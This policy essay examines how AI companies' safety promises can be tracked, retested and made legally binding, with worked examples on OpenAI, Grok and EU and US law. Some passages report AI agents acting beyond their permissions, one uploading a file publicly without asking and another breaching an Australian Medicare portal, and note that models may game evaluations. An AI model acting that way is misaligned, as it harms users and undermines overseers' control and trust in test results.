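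NHTSA can't verify the manufacturers' counts, and its *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* leaves out child seats, tyres and other equipment. A high completion rate doesn't show that the repair works. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars could pass school buses that had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. It said it had finished updating the software in every affected vehicle that November, which would be a 100% completion rate. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because the violations had continued, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

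NHTSA says most of the incidents happened after the update. That doesn't prove the update failed, since the cars may have driven many more miles since then, and NHTSA has not reached a conclusion. But it is a good reason for a register to record whether a company delivered a promised fix separately from whether the fix worked.

### Who tracks AI companies' promises

AI Lab Watch has a page listing AI companies' commitments, which its author said they intended to keep up to date. A page that depends on one person can easily fall behind, so it's worth checking the date of the newest entry before relying on it. The study of the White House commitments ends in 2024. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is still being published, most recently in July 2026, but it grades companies' safety practices in general.

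None of these three projects tracks each post-incident promise from its announcement to a retest of the product. Journalists and consumer groups have done that for a few products, such as the Kumma bear, but their results are scattered across news stories and reports, so a parent who wants to know whether a company is still keeping a particular promise has to find them all.

### What a promise register should contain

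A promise register is a public list that records each promise's wording, deadline, test and status, along with the evidence for that status. It should quote each promise exactly and include a saved copy of the page, because companies edit their websites. For example, a register would have kept both versions of OpenAI's promise about users whose age it can't determine.

Each entry also needs to specify in advance what would count as a breach. Otherwise the company and its critics can both claim they were right whatever happens. If the company gave no deadline, the people running the register should choose a reasonable one, explain their choice and invite the company to correct it.

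Whoever keeps the register, not the company, should assign each promise's status and record the date of the last check. The NTSB already assigns the status of its own recommendations. It can close one as "no longer applicable" if a company goes out of business, but that code would need changing for this register. Character.AI's bankruptcy didn't remove the danger to its teenage users, so an entry for its ban on under-18 chat should stay open and name the new owner.

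### A worked entry: OpenAI's announcement of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced a regular Community Safety Report and new safeguards against violence. Some of the safeguards apply to everyone. For example, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, and Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence. The entry below covers the report and two measures for teenagers.

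| Field | Community Safety Report | Stricter limits for teenagers | Alerts about paused accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI said | It will report every six months on community safety and how effective its safeguards are | It is "working to apply" stricter limits on information that could be misused when it predicts a user is under 18 | It is working on alerts to parents when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence |
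| OpenAI's deadline | "Early 2027" | Safeguards to "begin rolling out in the next few weeks" | No separate date |
| Register's deadline | 31 March 2027 | 31 March 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| Test | Read the report | Ask the same questions from teenage and adult accounts | Pause linked test accounts, with OpenAI's help, and wait for the alert |
| Breach | No report by the deadline, or no evidence on how well the safeguards work | Teenagers still get as much practical detail about weapons as adults | OpenAI pauses an account and the linked parent hears nothing |
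| Status in early December 2026 | Not yet due | Open, with no published outside test | Gradual rollout under way, according to OpenAI |

*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT "will stop" giving teenagers practical information about weapons. But OpenAI's own phrase was "working to apply", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), so OpenAI could argue that it promised only to try. The register can fairly treat the limits as a commitment, because OpenAI also said that the safeguards in the announcement would begin rolling out within weeks. But the register should print OpenAI's original words so that readers can disagree.

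"Begin rolling out" is a weak deadline too, because a company could meet it by changing the settings for one user. The register therefore sets a deadline of five months for the limits to reach ordinary accounts, which is generous for a measure due to start within weeks.

An outsider can test the teenage limits today. The stricter limits apply to adults only when their recent chats show warning signs, so a tester can ask the same harmless-sounding questions from an adult account and a teenage one, both with no history of violent chats. If the teenage account gets clearly less practical detail, OpenAI has at least begun to keep its promise. If the answers are the same, the limits may not have reached that account yet, and the tester should try again at the deadline. A separate test should use accounts that OpenAI has to identify as teenage from their behaviour and last more than two weeks,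 because OpenAI says age prediction can take that long.

Testing the alerts is as risky for outsiders as testing OpenAI's detection of banned users, because both require testers to hold violent conversations. OpenAI could avoid this risk by pausing agreed test accounts at times the testers don't know in advance. That would show whether the alerts arrive, but not whether the system pauses the right accounts.

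The Community Safety Report can't be checked yet because the first one will cover July to December 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not list the figures it will contain and promised only "meaningful findings", so OpenAI decides what is meaningful. OpenAI could publish a report full of anonymous examples on time, and parents could still learn nothing from it. But OpenAI also said the report would cover the effectiveness of its safeguards, so the register records a breach if the report contains no evidence about effectiveness, even if it is published on time.

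### What each kind of evidence can prove

A company's statement is the best evidence of what it promised, but weaker evidence of success, because the company chooses what to include. In its October announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo notes that the announcement included no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown by country or outcome.

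OpenAI supported the claim with links to two news stories. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. The farmer spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The other story was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two cases chosen by the company can show that referrals sometimes lead to police action, but they don't show how many of the 200 were justified.

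An outside retest shows what a product did on particular accounts on particular days. This is usually enough to refute a broad claim, such as Instagram's claim that adults can't message teenagers who don't follow them. A retest can't show how often real users encounter the problem or why it happens. For example, a tester who receives no alert from ChatGPT can't tell whether the software missed the conversation or a reviewer decided not to contact the parent.

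An auditor with internal access could check a random sample of real decisions, count how many families had linked their accounts and see whether a measure had reached every user. But the auditor needs the company's cooperation and may have to accept limits on publication. For example, the public has seen no findings from the Canadian AI Safety Institute's review of OpenAI. When AI Lab Watch announced its commitments page, it noted that no AI company had made a concrete commitment on using external auditors.

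Court documents can show what a company knew and when. An Evenflo engineer had to answer questions under oath about the company's crash tests, and New Mexico's lawsuit revealed Meta's internal figures on adults who sought to exploit children. Companies are unlikely to volunteer such evidence. But it often emerges years after the harm, lawyers select it to win a case, and a settlement can keep the rest private. The claims in a complaint are also only allegations until proven. Court documents are therefore better for explaining why an old promise failed than for checking whether a current one works.

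A good register would list the kind of evidence that supports each status, because "delivered, according to the company" is very different from "delivered, according to an outside test".

### OpenAI's reports on its own agents

A company's statement deserves more trust when it embarrasses the company. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its AI models and introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behaviour* (2026). In one case an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, uploaded a file to the public internet without asking the user.

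Nine days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several American government websites in unexpected ways, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

OpenAI has evidently done at least part of what it promised. The six September cases came to light during training or evaluation, so outsiders could hardly have discovered them. But nobody outside the company can tell what share of all cases these 19 represent. A rising total might mean that agents are behaving worse, that OpenAI is looking harder or that it is publishing more of what it finds, and a company that never looked would have no cases to report.

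Self-reporting also lets the company decide when to disclose an incident. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Most of the delay came before OpenAI announced its framework, so the delay doesn't show that OpenAI broke that promise. How much of the delay was OpenAI's fault depends on when it discovered the breach.

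Each report should give three dates: when the incident happened, when the company discovered it and when it told those affected. A register could then show the delay in each case and whether delays were getting shorter.

### How many trials a retest needs

If a tester runs 59 independent trials of a parental alert without a failure, the result rules out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence. If the alert failed exactly 5% of the time, each trial would have a 95% chance of success, and the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95^59, which is just under 0.05.

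For any failure rate *p*, the number of trials needed is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Above 10% | 29 |
| Above 5% | 59 |
| Above 1% | 299 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one trial fails, the tester needs more trials, 93 in total, to rule out a failure rate above 5%. Testers should choose the number of trials before they start, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good will eventually get a run of successes by luck.

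Showing that a protection is unreliable takes far fewer trials. The Youth AI Safety Institute received no alerts from more than a dozen new ChatGPT accounts. Twelve accounts without an alert rule out only alert rates above about 22%, because at that rate twelve misses in a row would happen about one time in twenty. Alerts might therefore still reach one family in five. But if they worked even half the time, twelve misses in a row would happen only once in 4,096 attempts.

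This calculation includes only accounts that had passed OpenAI's three-hour waiting period. If six of the twelve had passed it, the result would rule out only alert rates above about 39%.

The trials must also be independent, so the result of one must not affect or predict the result of another. Repeated trials on one account usually aren't independent. Suppose alerts always work on 90% of accounts and never work on the other 10%, perhaps because of a fault when parents link accounts. A tester who holds 59 conversations on one account has a 90% chance of seeing 59 alerts and concluding that the failure rate is below 5%, even though one family in ten gets no alerts.

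Running one conversation on each of 59 separate accounts would almost certainly reveal the fault. The accounts should differ in age, history, device and subscription type, because a tester who opens them all on one afternoon may test only how the system treats new accounts. Long conversations still need testing, but each should count as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

Showing that a product has improved takes even more trials. When Reuters tested Grok twice in January 2026, the share of prompts that produced sexualised images fell from 45 of 55 (82%) to 29 of 43 (67%). If Grok had not changed, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, Reuters would have needed about 140 independent prompts in each round.

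### Models that keep changing

A company can change a chatbot every week without telling anyone, so a test result may soon be out of date. A test that lasts five weeks may cover several versions, and its average result may not match any of them. Testers should run the main trials within a few days, record the model's name and the date, and repeat a smaller set of trials regularly. The register should mark a promise "needs retest" after a major model change, or after six months if no such change is known. The old result should stay visible because it is evidence of what the company once achieved.

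Frequent changes also make it harder to tell what caused an improvement, as with Kumma. If a toymaker promised better filters, only someone with access to both the filters and the AI model could test them separately. A parent only needs to know whether the whole toy is safe, but the register should not credit the filters with an improvement without evidence.

### Companies that prepare for the test

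If a company knows the exact test questions, it can fix its answers to those and change little else. The problem is worse when the company writes the test itself, as Evenflo and Graco did for their booster seats. It can also happen without bad intent, because engineers naturally start with the failures a published report describes.

Testers can publish their method and some of their questions but keep the rest secret until the next round. If ChatGPT answers 95% of the published questions suitably but only 70% of equally difficult secret ones, OpenAI has probably fixed the published examples rather than the underlying fault. Secret questions make it harder for a company to check the criticism, so testers should release them afterwards and write new ones. They should also use accounts that the company can't recognise as belonging to testers.

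AI models may also learn to do well on tests in unwanted ways. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and chief executive of the AI security company Gray Swan AI, told the Associated Press that cheating makes sense for a model whose objective is a good evaluation. This risk is another reason to make tests look like ordinary use.

### Who pays the tester

No source of funding for testers is entirely neutral. A tester paid by the company and hoping for more work may hesitate to publish a bad result. A campaign group has the opposite incentive, because bad results attract attention and donations. A government laboratory avoids both problems but depends on politicians for its budget.

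How the tester works probably matters more than who pays. The tester should set the pass mark before the first trial, have the right to publish whatever the result, and release enough detail for others to repeat the work. If companies pay, they could contribute to a common fund that assigns testers to products at random, so no company can choose a lenient one. The company should be able to correct factual errors before publication but not delay the report indefinitely.

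A consumer group could afford to test a parental alert this way several times a year. Fifty-nine half-hour conversations take about 30 hours, less than a week's work for one person, though setting up the accounts and checking the answers would add to that. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take about 150 hours, which would still be a modest expense for OpenAI, given that the system is meant to respond when a teenager mentions suicide.

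## How a promise can be made legally binding

A retest can show that a company has broken a promise, but the company risks only its reputation unless a law, an order or a contract sets a penalty. American and European authorities can set one in several ways. In some, they enforce promises the company chose to make. In others, lawmakers decide what the company must do, whatever it has promised.

### When a safety claim is deceptive

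A statement or omission is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that safety claims are material. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was hurt.

The FTC Act's ban on deception works best on claims about the present. A tester can show that "We alert parents within an hour" is false, but "We are working to improve our alerts" is false only if nobody is working on them. For a promise about the future, the FTC would generally need evidence, usually held inside the company, that the company never meant to keep it or had no good reason to think it could. A company that drops a promised safeguard two years later because its strategy has changed has probably not deceived anyone, unless it leaves the old claim on its website.

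The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It normally has to obtain an order, and can then seek civil penalties if the company violates the order. Some states can seek penalties without a prior order, as New Mexico did against Meta.

The FTC began with a study of how AI chatbots affect children. In September 2025 it demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). Claims Journal noted that such studies usually end in a report and can take years. Character.AI went bankrupt thirteen months after the FTC's demand.

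An FTC investigation followed in 2026. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked it to AI security incidents that companies had not previously disclosed. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, as *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) first reported. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The marketing materials matter because proving deception requires comparing what a company told people with what it knew. The FTC is using the demands to gather evidence, and they do not mean that either company has misled anyone.

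### Facebook's two orders

An FTC consent order can give a company's promises legal force, as one did with Facebook's privacy promises. In 2011 the agency accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook settled, and the order became final in August 2012. It carried no fine, but it barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy protections and required an outside assessor to examine its privacy programme every two years for twenty years.

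The accounting firm PwC did the assessments. Its report on the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough. Yet during those two years, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed data on millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. PwC had judged whether Facebook was operating the controls that Facebook itself had chosen, which doesn't show what outside developers did with the data.

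In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, for breaking the 2012 order. Without that order, the agency would have had trouble getting any fine. But the penalty came seven years after the order, and two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it too weak.

The new order corrected the main fault in the assessments. The assessor now has to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely mainly on what Facebook's managers say. This seems to have helped, because when the FTC alleged in 2023 that Facebook had broken the new order as well, it cited gaps that the new assessor had found. Facebook had also told parents that children using its Messenger Kids app could talk only to contacts their parents approved, but the FTC alleged that the app had let some children talk to strangers in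 group chats. Meta disputes the allegations.

A consent order usually covers only the kind of misconduct that led to it. Facebook's orders concern privacy, so they did little to enforce Instagram's later promises of safety tools for teenagers. Similarly, Graco's order on defects did not cover its side-impact tests.

### Binding commitments in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a quicker way to turn a company's promise into a legal duty. The Act regulates online platforms and search engines, and its strictest rules apply to services that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. While the European Commission is investigating one of these large services, the company can offer commitments. Under Article 71, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The Commission must reject commitments that can't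 ensure compliance. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, the facts change materially or the company gave it misleading information.

In *Digital Services Act*, Peers (2026) calls this "in effect, a settlement". The company avoids a possible fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission avoids years of litigation.

TikTok was the first to use the procedure. In April 2024 it launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends, in France and Spain without first sending the Commission the risk assessment the Act requires. The Commission opened a case on 22 April and warned that it might suspend the rewards. Two days later TikTok suspended them voluntarily. At that point TikTok's promise was much like Instagram's 2021 pause on an app for children, because TikTok could have resumed the rewards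 whenever it liked.

TikTok committed to withdraw its Lite Rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another programme that got around the withdrawal. On 5 August 2024, the European Commission made both commitments binding (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). Any breach of them now counts as a breach of the Digital Services Act. The case took 105 days.

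TikTok's case was easy because it was giving up a new feature, and anyone could see that the feature had gone. Commitments to change how a large service works are harder to write and to check. In June 2025 the Commission accepted a long list of commitments from the shopping site AliExpress (European Commission, *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding*, 2025). One was to give users a "user-friendly option" for controlling personalisation. Chapman (2025), in *Lessons From AliExpress’ Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, objects that this sets no measurable goal. AliExpress also promised that an internal team would monitor whether the commitments worked, and Chapman wants outsiders to check as well. Making a vague promise binding doesn't make it clearer, but the company now has to argue about its meaning with a regulator that can fine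 it.

Later commitments have had firmer deadlines. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's promise to make it easier to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram and to challenge moderation decisions. It gave Meta four months to deliver (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The acceptance came thirteen months after the Commission's preliminary findings, so the procedure can be slower than it was with TikTok Lite.

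Commitments on one subject do not protect a company from enforcement on others. The Commission fined AliExpress a record €550 million in July 2026 over unsafe and counterfeit goods (ABC News, *EU hits AliExpress with record 550M-euro fine over unsafe and counterfeit goods*, 2026). The company's commitments of the year before had left the investigation into illegal products open. More than two years after TikTok gave up the Lite rewards, the Commission preliminarily found its main feed in breach, saying that its recommendations can draw users into "rabbit holes" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Fixing the feed would cost TikTok far more than dropping a points scheme.

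The procedure could soon matter for AI. According to Peers, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026, which brings it under the strictest rules. If the Commission opened a case about teenagers' safety, OpenAI could offer its parental alerts as a binding commitment, with a maximum delay and failure rate. But the Commission can accept commitments only during a case and only to secure compliance with the Act, so it can't make every promise on a company's blog enforceable. Peers adds that the courts have not settled whether individuals can sue over breaches.

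Britain's regulator, Ofcom, took a looser approach in May 2026, when it accepted X's targets for reviewing reports of terrorist and hate content without naming a penalty for missing them. X met the targets in its first quarterly report, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). But the targets covered only how fast X reviewed reports, and Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X was taking illegal content down, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*.

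### When a voluntary standard is good enough

Under American product law, a voluntary promise can take the place of a rule if it meets two conditions. For most consumer products, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must rely on a voluntary standard if following it would adequately reduce the risk and enough of the industry is likely to follow it, which the law calls "substantial compliance." If the standard fails either condition, the agency may write its own rule. The law sets no percentage for substantial compliance, so the CPSC decides case by case.

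Portable generators show why both parts matter. Their exhaust contains carbon monoxide, which kills people who run them indoors. When the CPSC proposed a rule in 2023, it considered two voluntary standards. It thought one was good enough but did not expect enough manufacturers to follow it, and it thought the other, written by the manufacturers' association, was too weak.

A chatbot on a website is probably not legally a "consumer product", although an AI toy is. The test is still a sensible way to judge whether AI companies' promises make a law unnecessary. On the first part of the test, no agreed standard sets how often a chatbot must refer a suicidal teenager to help, or how quickly a parent must be told. The Youth AI Safety Institute's 95% threshold for crisis referrals could serve as one, but it is the institute's own, and ChatGPT did not meet it.

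On average, the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments showed evidence of keeping just over half of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) warns that even if the largest companies all complied, teenagers could move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. Regulators should therefore measure compliance by the share of teenagers' chatbot use that a standard covers, rather than the number of companies that sign it.

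The carmakers' pledge on automatic brakes would easily have passed the second part, since all twenty companies kept it. It would have had more trouble with the first, because NHTSA later decided that cars needed much better brakes than the pledge required. An AI pledge could fail the first part in the same way if companies agreed on a threshold they had all already met.

A drawback of the test is that an industry that wants to avoid a rule can write a weak standard, comply with it fully and spend years arguing with the regulator about whether it is adequate.

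### Laws that hold companies to their own plans

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether the developer is following its framework. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.

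These laws require a company to keep its plan as well as mean it, so they cover sincere promises that are later broken, which deception law handles badly. They also cover companies that would otherwise have promised nothing. But they deal with disasters, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon, so they would not make OpenAI's parental alerts or Character.AI's ban on under-18 chat enforceable.

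The company also writes the plan. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how much room this leaves for interpretation. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a certain test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule didn't apply to coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI classified a new model as highly capable in cybersecurity but did not clearly apply all the safeguards that its framework seemed to require, calling the framework's wording "ambiguous". Two outside critics disagreed, but no independent body could settle the matter before the release.

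Gallagher writes for a publication that draws on the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' policies and is critical of them. The companies dispute some of the group's interpretations. But the xAI example needs little interpretation, because the company set a numerical limit and then released a model that exceeded it. SB 53 would now let California's attorney general bring a case over such a release if xAI's framework still contained the limit.

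The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety plan might cost it more than the fine, particularly if it was about to sell shares.

### Laws that set the duty directly

California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, sets out safety measures that operators of companion chatbots must take. They must have and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. They must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

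Unlike SB 53, this law lets people injured by a violation sue without waiting for an attorney general to act. They can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more, and ask the court to order the company to comply. But the rules for minors depend on what the company knows, which gives it little reason to find out who is under 18. A company can also comply with the reminders while doing nothing about the conversations in between.

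A duty of care would require a company to take reasonable precautions against harms it could foresee, including ones legislators hadn't anticipated. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wants Congress to adopt one for chatbots used by minors and to require companies to test their products for risks to minors and publish the results. No federal law now specifically requires either. The group argues that under such a law OpenAI would probably have found ChatGPT's failures to refer users in crisis to help before launch. That seems right, since the Youth AI Safety Institute found them with a few thousand prompts.

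The disadvantage of a general duty to act reasonably is that nobody knows exactly what "reasonable" requires until courts have decided some cases, and those cases start after someone has been harmed. With a specific rule, a company knows in advance what it has to do, but the rule covers only what it mentions. Canada's Bill C-34 combines a general duty with a precise crisis protocol, and other legislatures could do the same.

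The main laws stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Law | What it enforces | Maximum penalty | Who can sue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Truthful claims | Usually no fine for a first deception, but civil penalties for breaking an order | The FTC | In force |
| Digital Services Act | The Act's duties and any binding commitments | 6% of worldwide turnover | The Commission for the largest services, with private suits unsettled | In force |
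| SB 53 | The company's own framework, among other duties | $1 million per violation | California's attorney general | In force |
| RAISE Act | The company's own framework, among other duties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | New York's attorney general | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| SB 243 | Specific duties for companion chatbots | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation | People injured by a violation | In force |

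The White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, according to Gallagher. If Congress did so without passing a federal law of similar strength, most of what the last three rows of the table describe could disappear.

### Grok: when the law was already there

X and xAI already had legal duties when Grok began undressing people in photographs. Grok's image tools became available to all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

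About two weeks after X promised restrictions on 14 January 2026, Reuters reporters showed that the chatbot was still producing such images, but deciding whether X had broken the law has taken much longer.

Ofcom opened an investigation under Britain's Online Safety Act on 12 January, before the promise. On 15 January it called X's new measures a "welcome development" but continued investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. It was right to continue, as the retests soon showed. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have the site blocked.

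By October Ofcom had reached no provisional decision. While investigating, it had found a separate fault that in some circumstances let users see pornography on X without proving their age, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then dropped that part of the case to concentrate on illegal content, without deciding whether X had broken the law. An investigation can evidently get a fault fixed without a fine, though X might have responded more slowly to a regulator that couldn't impose one.

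According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, many chatbots are also partly or wholly outside British law, which covers a chatbot only if the service lets users interact with one another, searches the internet or produces pornography. The investigation therefore concerns X as a social network, but the worst results in Reuters' second round came from private use of the chatbot.

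The European Commission opened its own case in January and had not concluded it by 3 December. Very large platforms must assess the risks of their services and related systems every year. Vergnolle read X's three annual reports and found that none had assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If she is right, X was already breaking this rule before the scandal began, and regulators could have found the omission by reading the reports.

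California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation the day X made its promise. Two days later he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop the creation and spread of sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Such a letter carries no penalty, but a company that receives one can hardly claim later that it didn't know about the problem.

On 23 November Oregon and Virginia sued X, SpaceX and SpaceX's AI subsidiary under their consumer protection laws. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses them of promoting X and Grok as safe. Virginia alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", according to Rankin, and points to a "spicy mode" that the company marketed. If the states prove that, they will not need to rely on the January promise, because the deception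 would have begun before it. The AI subsidiary says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that it reports such users to the police.

Nearly eleven months after the promise, none of these authorities had announced a penalty over Grok's images. Part of the delay is needed for fairness, since a regulator has to gather evidence and let the company respond to it. Vergnolle also describes intense pressure from the US administration on European regulators to enforce the Act less. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect at the start of December, and she asks whether Europe needed it or only had to enforce its existing rules. A specific ban may be quicker to enforce than a general duty to assess risks, because the regulator has less to prove. But the ban won't help if regulators take as long to reach their first decision under it.

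### Would companies promise less?

A company that knows a regulator can enforce its promises may make fewer of them, and Anthropic's behavior is some evidence of this. Anthropic supported SB 53, and its voluntary safety policy was the most detailed in the industry. But shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it, according to Gallagher. The detailed policy remained voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped that policy's commitment to pause.

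The thinner document is good evidence for the objection. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is weaker evidence, because SB 53 didn't bind the company to it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, blamed the decision on competitors who were "blazing ahead". Other developers have also weakened voluntary pledges, so keeping promises unenforceable doesn't preserve them.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think that Anthropic had given in. Legal penalties would presumably add to this pressure, which is a strong argument for having someone other than the company measure its systems' capabilities.

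Companies sometimes promise as much or more when the promise is binding. TikTok gave up its rewards permanently to settle a case, and X gave Ofcom numerical targets that it is unlikely to have volunteered. OpenAI's unenforceable letter to Canada had no deadlines. Companies seem to promise more when an authority can offer something in return, such as closing a case. When it can't, lawmakers can set a minimum that every plan must contain, so that a company can't comply by publishing a plan with little in it.

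### Slow rules and outdated rules

Congress passed the toy safety law a year after Mattel's largest recall, and California enacted SB 243 a year after Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI. Lawmakers could act quickly in both cases because they didn't need to invent a new measuring instrument. The federal side-impact test for child seats took 26 years, largely because of missed deadlines and the work of developing a reliable test dummy. A delay that long would be a bigger problem for AI products, which change far faster than car seats.

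A rule can also preserve a bad test. The old toy standard tested water beads against a hole that was far too wide, and once such a test is law, manufacturers have little reason to do better. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher quotes, argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and he is probably right about the technical details. Gallagher proposes letting an expert body write the technical standards under a regulator's supervision, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American company accounts.

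Lawmakers can also require a result and leave the method open. A requirement that parents receive an alert within an hour in 95% of test cases would still make sense after OpenAI replaced the whole model, whereas a rule about which words should trigger an alert might be useless within months. Other safeguards against outdated requirements include the EU's power to reopen a case when the facts change and the procedure that updates the American toy standard unless the CPSC objects.

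### The cost to small companies

Fixed costs are hardest on small companies, as woodworkers found after 2008 when they had to pay for lead tests. Several of the new laws take this into account. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the strictest European rules apply only to the largest services. But SB 243 has no exemption for small operators.

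For children's safety, California was probably right not to exempt small companies. A small company's chatbot can harm the child using it as much as ChatGPT can, and Alilo's bunny performed worse than many products from bigger firms. Small companies are also less able to pay for harm afterwards. Even Character.AI, with millions of users, owed more than its sale is likely to raise.

Lawmakers can instead reduce the cost of proving compliance. A small company could afford a test of 59 conversations once or twice a year, but not every time it changes a prompt. A regulator could publish a free set of test conversations and let small companies report once a year on a short form. Congress gave small toymakers similar relief in 2011.
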